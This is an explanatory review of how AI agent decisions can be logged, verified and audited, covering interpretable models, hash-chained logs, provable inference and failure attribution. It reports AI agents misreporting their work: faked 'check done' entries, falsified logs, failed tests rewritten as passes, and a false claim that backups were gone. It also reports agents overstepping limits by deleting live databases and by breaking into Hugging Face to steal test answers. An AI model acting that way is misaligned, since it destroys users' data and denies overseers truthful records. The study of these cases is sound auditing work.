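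The paper proves that the meta-agent never accepts a change that breaks a rule and that each of its decisions adds exactly one entry to the log. A human supervisor can override the rules but must record the decision in the same format.

Suppose the invented shop adopted this design, with a rule that no claim between 31 and 45 days old may close until the claim's file contains the result of a fault check. The log might look like this:

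| Proposal | Result | Logged reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the claim | Turned down | No fault check in the file |
| Add the day-12 note and the result of the check | Accepted | All rules hold |
| Hand the claim to a human | Accepted | All rules hold |

The design would have prevented the mistake and kept a record of the attempt. But somebody had to think of the rule first, and the paper acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. The rules also apply only to the state, so a sub-agent that wrote "fault check done" without doing the check would satisfy them.

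An auditor should also be careful with the logged reasons, because they can be incomplete. The meta-agent checks the rules in order and stops at the first failure, so if a proposal breaks two rules, the log contains only the earlier one. The log also gives no reason for the first line of the table. The sub-agent proposed a refusal, perhaps because a language model recommended it, and the meta-agent did not require a reason.

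### The TRACE robot framework

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes recording more in each entry. Temel's framework, TRACE, is unrelated to Hagar's research software of the same name. For every action, a robot logs the command, the alternatives it considered, its rationale and the conditions under which it would have acted differently. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 metres away and the estimated risk of collision was 0.70. According to the log, the robot would have slowed down if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

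The customer in the refund case wants this kind of answer. Whether it is a by-product of the architecture depends on how the robot chooses. If a program compares the distance with a fixed threshold, it can copy that threshold into the log as "would slow at 2 metres". If a neural network chooses, someone has to estimate the condition by trying other distances, and the entry becomes a post-hoc explanation written very quickly. TRACE also accepts neural networks for perception. Its log can link the worker to a laser scan and a cluster of points, but it can't show why a network classified the cluster as a person.

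Temel tested the framework on 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse and reports that 98.6% of the factors behind decisions could be traced to sensor evidence, the record was 99.0% continuous, and 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed. I give these figures very little weight because they largely reflect failure rates that Temel chose. For example, the simulation included a preset 2% chance of a truncated rationale and a 2.5% chance that the alternative conditions would not be ready in time.

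The comparison with older methods is weaker still. The paper gives traceability figures of 25% to 30% for LIME and 30% to 35% for SHAP, but Temel did not run either method. The figures are estimates based on the kind of output each method produces.

The reconstructability score has problems of its own. For a decision $d$ it is

$$DR(d)=\mathbf 1[\text{action}\in\text{log}]\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{alternatives}\in\text{log}]\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{rationale}\in\text{log}]$$

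where each term is 1 if the field exists and 0 if it does not. A rationale that consisted of the word "because" would earn full marks. The reported total does not fit the definition either. Temel states that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which gives 95.4%. The figure of 98.1% is the average of the scores for five scenarios, and those scores include 96.6% and 98.2%. Each scenario had 100 decisions that could score only 0 or 1, so its result should have been a whole percentage. Perhaps the software gave partial credit.

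The design is still sensible, but the evaluation does not show whether an investigator could use the log. Temel partly concedes this by planning studies with real investigators.

The storage estimate is more useful. At ten decisions a second and 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, each robot produces 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Keeping six months of records for 100,000 robots would take over 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) at the lower rate and about 75 petabytes at the higher one. Temel projects that compression could reduce the 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but has not tested this at scale.

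The paper also suggests keeping full detail on every decision for 24 hours, then keeping it only for flagged decisions and summarizing the rest. This would work poorly for refunds, because a customer may take weeks to complain about a refusal that nobody flagged. A refund agent makes far fewer than ten decisions a second, so the shop could probably afford to keep full detail on all of them.

### Models that people can read

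All of these designs record what passes between components. Another approach is to replace the opaque component with one that people can read. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation that matched a model in every case would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the original, and any other explanation would be wrong about some cases. Rudin also rejected the assumption that an interpretable model has to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as a person's age.

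The invented refund policy suits a readable model very well. The model gives a claim 0 points if the order is at most 30 days old, 1 point if it is 31 to 45 days old, and 2 if it is older. It subtracts 1 if the item is faulty, and refuses the claim if the total is 1 or more. The 34-day order scores 1 if no fault is recorded and 0 if one is. Explaining this result doesn't require SHAP, so there is no baseline to choose.

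This model would still have refused the customer, because the fault note would not have reached it. Even if it had, the model could not have read it. Something else, most obviously a language model, would have to turn the customer's sentences into a yes or no for "faulty".

Researchers have therefore tried to make more powerful models readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey these attempts in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They call a model interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing one of them changes the result. In some language models, for example, a router sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks. Software could log the router's choices, but the log would only list subnetwork numbers, and somebody would still have to find out what each subnetwork did.

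### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model uses names that people already understand. It works in two stages:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

The first stage, $\phi$, is a neural network that turns the input $x$ into a list $c$ of scores for concepts chosen by people. The second stage, $\psi$, computes the output $y$ from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum. In the refund case, $\phi$ might score the customer's messages for "reports a fault" and "has changed their mind". The second stage needs these scores, so they are available to log without extra computation.

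A score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose that in the shop's old records, customers who wrote angrily were refused more often. If developers train both stages together to predict refusals, the network may learn to score "reports a fault" at 0.20 for a calm message and 0.10 for an angry one, even though neither message mentions a fault. The second stage can then use the difference to refuse angry customers. Researchers call this leakage. The log would contain the exact scores that produced the refusal, but their label would describe only part of what they measured. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 limits how much can leak, but it also discards how certain the network was.

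A strict bottleneck can also make a model less accurate, because the list of concepts may omit something relevant. Some developers add a side channel for information the concepts do not cover, and train the model to rely on the concepts as much as possible. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe this as giving up some fidelity to gain capability. Part of the output then depends on the unnamed information in the side channel.

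### Language models built to be readable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a concept bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they built software that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 of them. An ordinary model gives each possible next token $y$ a score by multiplying its final internal state $h$ by a set of weights $W_y$. Steerling-8B assembles that state from separate parts. In outline,

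$$h^\top W_y=(h_{\text{named}}+h_{\text{unnamed}}+h_{\text{rest}})^\top W_y$$

so the score divides exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed ones and a remainder. The model has to compute these parts in order to produce the token, which makes them a true by-product. A developer can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

However, the exact division applies only to the last step. An ordinary transformer still computes how strongly to activate each concept, so a log might show that a concept like "time limits" favoured the first word of a refusal without showing why the transformer activated it.

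Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap may be due as much to Steerling-8B's smaller training run as to the bottleneck. In tests with smaller models, including concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

OpenAI's weight-sparse models, including the one with the small circuit for matching quotation marks, can be read in much finer detail but cost far more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. On a set of simple programming tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

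The researchers predicted a mistake by reading one of these circuits. The model determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Someone with only a log of inputs and outputs could have found that failure only by chance.

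The researchers spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers say that building leading models this way will be infeasible.

Even in sparse models, most of the working parts still have no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule describing those places, then tested the rule on new text. Under their strictest test, these proportions of non-zero weights had a rule that held up:

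| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The sparse models are clearly better, but this kind of rule describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

### When the opaque part makes the choice

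For now, a business that wants a capable agent has to accept an opaque network somewhere inside it. How much the surrounding log explains depends mainly on how much of the decision the network makes. The invented shop could divide the work in at least three ways:

| Design | What the network decides | What the log leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the reply | What to look up and what to do | Why it refused, and why it never read the notes |
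| The model proposes and code checks the rules | Which action to propose | Why it proposed a refusal |
| The model reads the notes and code applies the policy | Whether a note reports a fault | Why it answered yes or no |

In the last design, ordinary code fetches the customer's notes for every claim between 31 and 45 days old, so the agent cannot skip them. The model answers one question and identifies the note it relied on. Code then applies the 45-day clause and logs the result. This makes the model's answer much easier to check, because anyone can open the note and see whether it mentions a fault, whereas an auditor has no document to compare with "I should refuse". The network itself is no easier to read than before.

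A form of leakage can reappear here if the model is given the policy and the order's age. It may be biased towards a refusal and answer "no fault reported" to fit. The log would then record a decision as if it were a fact about the note. The shop could reduce this risk by withholding the policy and the dates from the model at that step, and by having staff check a sample of its answers.

Code is less flexible than a language model because it can apply only the rules that somebody wrote in advance, and customers have problems that no policy mentions. If a customer returned an unopened item on day 34 after two weeks in hospital, the code would refuse the refund, whereas a language model might flag the claim for a person to review. The shop could let the model send such claims to a human but never let it refuse one, so that a choice nobody can explain would take up some staff time but would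 not deny a customer a refund.

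## How can an auditor tell that the record is true and complete?

A decision trace can have every necessary field and still mislead an auditor, because the company under investigation usually keeps the file. Three kinds of fault are possible, and each needs a different check:

| Fault | Invented example from the refund case | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed an entry later | After the complaint, an employee rewrites the log to include a check for fault reports | A fingerprint of the original log, held by an outsider |
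| Nobody wrote the entry | The agent sent the customer an earlier reply, but its software did not log it | The mail server's own list of messages |
| The entry was false from the start | The software logs "notes checked, no fault found" without querying the notes | The customer database's own list of queries |

### Hash chains

The usual protection against later changes is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the one before:

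$$C_i=H(C_{i-1}\,\|\,X_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is entry number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Three entries from the invented refusal might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to three characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order record: 34 days old | 000 | a41 |
| 2 | Read refund policy, version 12 | a41 | 7c9 |
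| 3 | Sent refusal | 7c9 | e02 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "Read customer notes: no fault reported". Its hash might change to 3b8, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, 7c9, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

Deleting entry 3 is easier to hide. Entries 1 and 2 still match, and nothing in them shows that a third entry existed. The employee could also hide the change to entry 2 by recomputing every later hash. Both tricks fail if someone outside the shop has kept the number of entries and the latest hash, in this case 3 and e02. Giving these values to an outsider is called anchoring.

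Many logs also carry digital signatures. The shop signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. This prevents other people from forging the shop's log and makes it hard for the shop to disown it. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of their four levels of integrity, but a shop that holds its own key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

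### Auditing a log keeper who may cheat

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for an untrusted keeper and more efficient than earlier hash-chained logs. After each event, the keeper signs and publishes a hash that covers the whole log so far. An auditor can then demand proof that a particular entry is in the log, or that the current log still contains everything in an earlier version. A keeper who has gone back to an old version and continued it differently can't provide the second proof.

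With a hash chain, either proof requires all the entries in between. Crosby and Wallach instead used a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash is left. In a log of eight entries, the keeper can prove that entry 3 is present by supplying the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them and checks that the result matches the published hash. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, the proof was about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in this way (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). The invented shop could use one to show the customer that the refusal was in its log without handing over other customers' entries.

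Crosby and Wallach point out that the protection depends on audits, because a keeper who knows that nobody will audit a published hash can freely tamper with the entries it covers. A keeper might also show different logs to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the hashes they receive. The design also assumes that whoever submits an event describes it correctly. For an AI agent, the submitter is usually the agent's own software, which may be what the auditor is investigating.

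### A valid seal on a false log

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when that software writes false logs. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made aider falsify the log in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification every time because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

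Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model requested several in one reply, the software rejected the reply without logging the reply or the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving invalid arguments, left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although the logs looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

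Checking the agent's log against a second record worked much better. A separate program recorded every message between the agent's software and the model, every process the software started, and every file it changed. An item found only in this second record was an omission from the agent's log, and an item found only in the agent's log was a fabrication or a rewrite. On new runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

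They also tested a harder case, in which the agent's software changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them. The ledger of messages therefore contained the false results, but the record of processes included each test's exit code, which exposed all 11. In the invented refund case, if the software sent the model "no fault on record" without checking the database, a ledger of messages would repeat the false statement, but the database's own list of queries would show that the software had not checked.

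The ledger itself still has to be checked against an independent source. Dai and colleagues compared it with the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, all of which matched exactly. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

### What it takes to support a claim

Companies often make claims about everything an agent does, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict may be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. Support depends on three conditions:

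- *Coverage.* The evidence must rule out an unrecorded action that broke the policy. A record that the agent and its operators do not write can provide this.
- *Authorisation bound to arguments.* If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that someone approved the action with its particular details, such as the recipient of an email. In the invented shop, an entry that reads "manager approved refund" would not show whether the manager had approved $40 or the $400 that the agent paid.
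- *Completeness beyond integrity.* Someone must check separately that the log includes every action, because valid hashes and signatures only protect the entries it contains.

Zhao proves that each condition is necessary by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose the invented shop claims that last month its agent read the customer's notes before refusing any order between 31 and 45 days old. In one history, the agent refused 40 such orders and read the notes each time. In the other, it also refused a 41st without reading the notes and didn't log it. The logs, their signatures and any hashes held by outsiders are the same in both histories, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the claim is undecidable. If a mail server had recorded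 41 refusals, the auditor could tell the two histories apart.

The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's software records them, its log can look the same whether or not a person approved anything. An auditor therefore has to consider who wrote a record as well as what it contains. The proofs assume that the independent writer is accurate and that the company under audit can't alter that writer's records. This may be optimistic if one company runs both the agent and the system that records its actions.

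A claim is easier to contradict than to support. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's log contains a chat-window confirmation for an email to the press, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim that every email met the approval policy. In another example, a signed log that passes verification lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the extra email, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

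The most useful independent record for checking the refusal itself would be the customer database's query log. If complete, it would show whether the agent never read the notes or its software failed to log the read. The customer also has the refusal email, which the shop can't edit.

### A current tool: Halo-record

Some of these protections are now available as ordinary software. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash-chained file. Anyone with the file can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

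Kuan's project page, *halo-record*, warns that someone who holds their own chain can delete a bad day's records and recompute the hashes. It proposes an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. The page calls this a completeness check, but the check can show only that no record the witness has already counted has disappeared. It would not reveal actions the software never logged, or recent records an operator removed before the witness next stored the values.

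Halo-record protects privacy by storing hashes and redacted summaries of arguments instead of the originals. This is sensible for customer data, but the summaries may leave out what an auditor needs. If the invented shop kept a full copy of the agent's context elsewhere, an auditor could use a hash recorded at the time to confirm that the copy was genuine. The auditor could not tell from the hash alone whether the context included the 45-day clause.

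The package can also import records from OpenTelemetry and gateway logs. It labels each record's source, but any gaps in the original logs remain. Kuan told Zorz that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Proving which model answered

The invented log lists the model as Model 2.1, but if the shop rents its model, it has to trust the provider that this was the model that ran. A proof of inference could remove the need for that trust. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the model's weights. The provider can then prove mathematically that a model with those weights produced a particular output from a particular input.

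Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system of this kind. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, it has proved outputs from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, without revealing the weights. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only one output token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

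Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including any random choice of tokens. For models of around 30 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Each proof also reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

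This delay would make it impractical to prove every message, but 6.4 cents is little to spend on a disputed refund. Sable's calculation always gives the same result from the same inputs, so a provider that kept the inputs could presumably wait for a complaint before producing the proof.

A more serious difficulty is that both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, so the two versions can give different results for the same input. With Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version agreed with the ordinary model on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. The proof would apply to customers' replies only if the provider served them the whole-number version.

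Checking samples of the computation is faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, while the paper's sampling method took milliseconds but gave weaker assurance. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies sampling to ordinary models, so the provider doesn't have to serve a different version. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass the check.

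Even a perfect proof would cover only the step from context to output. It could show that Model 2.1 generated the refusal from a context with no fault note, but not whether the order record was accurate or why the agent had not fetched the notes.

### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an auditor has no log to verify, because companies lose logs and people copy an agent's output into emails and reports without the record of how it was made. Nian and colleagues summarise experiments on recovering some of this information with implicit execution tracing, a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026). As each agent in a group writes, software slightly shifts the agent's choice of tokens in a pattern set by that agent's secret key. An auditor who has the keys can search the finished text for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote each part.

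In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. The overlap between the passages it recovered and the real ones scored 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, its attribution accuracy fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the comparison methods.

This is a poor substitute for logging. The software must add the patterns as the agents write, so a company can't apply the method to text it already has. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't check compliance with a policy or repair altered records. For the invented refusal, it could confirm that the shop's agent wrote the message, which nobody disputes. The message would not show which records the agent had read, so the auditor would learn more from the database's query log, if the shop still had it.

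## Can investigators find the cause of a failure in a trace?

Even a complete and genuine trace may not explain why something went wrong. One of the most detailed public investigations of an automated system's log followed the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her while its automated driving system was in control and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

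### The last six seconds in Tempe

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected her. The driving system's log shows how it classified her from then on, and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
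| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of that kind of object and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. But whenever the classification changed, the system dropped the history and treated the object as new. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they were standing still. If it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it assumed she was moving along the lane with the traffic. Her earlier positions, had the system kept them, would have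 shown that she was crossing the lane.

Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

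By then the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. The system was designed to brake hard after the delay only if this would prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, which it started to do 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

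### What the log could not explain

The driving system reported no faults during the trip. Someone with only the log could have seen the labels change and the system respond late, but would have needed to know the design to tell that the software was working as Uber intended. Uber explained the one-second delay, much as people who knew the medicine had to explain MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using a tablet on which operators flagged unusual events, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A camera had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television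 show throughout the trip.

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The evidence for these factors came mostly from interviews and company documents, and nothing in the driving system's log would have led investigators to them. For example, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn. The company could not document how often managers checked the videos of operators at work, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's.

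The investigators relied on simulations and tests to find out what might have prevented the crash. The car had come with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed of impact to under 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

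Uber supplied the log, so the investigators depended on a company they were investigating. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the driving system consisted of an NTSB investigator, a senior manager from Uber's self-driving division and a director from Volvo. Uber's data on the car's movements matched data from Volvo's equipment. But Volvo's equipment did not record how Uber's software classified the pedestrian, so the investigators could not check that part of the log the same way.

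### When the agent confesses

Coding agents have also given wrong accounts of their own failures. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. When questioned, the agent said it had run commands without permission and panicked when its queries came back empty.

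The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database because it had destroyed them all. He tried anyway and the restore worked, according to a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin's attempt to recover the data disproved the agent's claim that this was impossible. No log could confirm the claim that the agent panicked. A trace could show that some queries returned nothing and that a command to delete data came next, but "panicked" is just the agent's description of what happened in between. People tend to believe a confession because admitting fault usually harms the person who confesses. The agent lost nothing by apologizing, and its apology came with a false statement that could have made Lemkin give up on his data.

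An agent's confession can also lead investigators to look in the wrong place. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The same command deleted the backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. When asked to explain, the agent said it had guessed instead of checking and had run a destructive command nobody requested.

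PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, placed more blame on the systems around the agent, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data and let a single request delete that volume without confirmation. The agent also had access to a token with very broad permissions. The agent's confession may have been accurate, but it would not explain why one bad command could do so much damage.

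### Reconstructing agent incidents from records

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a company blog post, describes a third deletion and how to trace it through several records. The first was the database's internal system tables, which show whether someone removed the data tables or only emptied them. The transcript of a coding agent's session contained the exact command, along with the agent's notes describing the operation as read-only. The agent had picked up the password for the live database from a stray settings file on a developer's computer.

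An investigator who read only the agent's notes would have concluded that the agent had changed nothing. The post treats the notes as confirmation of what the agent believed. I would treat them only as a record of what it wrote, although they do make it less likely that the destruction was deliberate.

A much larger investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

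OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings, and invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions from their report, except where they note otherwise.

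However, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened in that week, but investigators restricted in this way can miss an earlier cause. METR, which published the outside report, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. It also wants investigators to work out how the agents' "motives" arose from their training and the conditions in which they ran. A trace of the incident can help show those conditions, but it doesn't cover the training, which happened earlier.

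### Attribution and traces on the same runs

Chaduvula and colleagues compare traces with attribution most directly, but the details of their study make the result less decisive than it first appears. They used 50 airline customer-service tasks, done by an agent running o4-mini, and 33 web research tasks, done by an agent running GPT-4.1. GPT-5 checked the traces for six faults, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task.

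The researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no features, one for each fault. They trained a simple model to predict from these features whether the run had succeeded, then used SHAP to explain that model. SHAP gave the highest average scores to straying from the user's intent (0.473), losing track of the state (0.422) and using tools incorrectly (0.415).

SHAP's input was a summary written by GPT-5, not the agent or its traces. The summary left out the step at which each fault occurred, so an attribution method could hardly have located a fault from it.

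The study also can't show that GPT-5's own diagnoses were right, because nobody had established independently where each run went wrong. GPT-5 often found faults in runs that succeeded:

| Fault in the airline tasks | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state | 53% | 19% |
| Strayed from the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
| Did not notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% |
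| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Failure to recover from an error was equally common in failed and successful runs, and incorrect tool use was more common in successful ones. An investigator who read only a failed run would not see this and might take an unrecovered error for the cause. The percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's overall results list 22 and 28, so at least some runs seem to have changed category.

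The web tasks provide even less evidence, since only two of the 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 found a wrong choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in neither of the successful ones. If the fault were equally common in successful runs, there would still be about a 27% chance that neither of the two had it.

Chaduvula and colleagues did not ask people to use either kind of output, so their study does not show whether a trace or an explanation would better help a person judge a decision.

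### Locating the faulty step

To measure whether a diagnosis is correct, researchers need failed runs in which they know the faulty step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

$$i^*=\min\{\,i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)})=0\,\}$$

Here $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ is the run as it would have continued if someone had corrected step $i$, and $Z$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The first visible symptom may appear long after this step. For example, an agent might copy a wrong figure that makes a calculation fail 30 steps later.

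In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a widely used test of whether a method can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes as coming from two multi-agent systems running GPT-4o. In the original experiments, the best method for each task identified the agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the step only 14.2% of the time. On TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, with 148 annotated traces, the best model scored 11%. Current models are much more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to how well they would do.

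A method's score also depends on what is measured. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent, because one agent may act many times. The invented refund case has only one agent, so any method would identify the right agent, and the shop would learn nothing. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that accepts answers within a fixed distance of the right step. This is reasonable for a run of 200 steps, where a near miss would still save an investigator a lot of reading. In the four-step refund log, accepting answers one step away could count three of the four steps as correct.

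Length makes the task harder even for a careful reader. Suppose a model reads a trace one step at a time, stops at the first step that looks wrong, and mistakenly objects to 2% of sound steps. If the real fault is at step 10, the model has an 83% chance of getting there without a false alarm. If it is at step 100, the chance is

$$0.98^{99}\approx 0.14$$

Reading the whole trace at once avoids stopping too early, but the model must then find one bad step among many sound ones. *BLADE* (2026) includes both approaches among its seven comparison methods, along with a binary search, which repeatedly narrows the trace to the half that seems to contain the fault.

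### Is there only one faulty step?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the near-random results to Who&When's assumption that each failure has one right answer. It argues that a failure can have several reasonable diagnoses and recommends sampling many diagnoses from different models.

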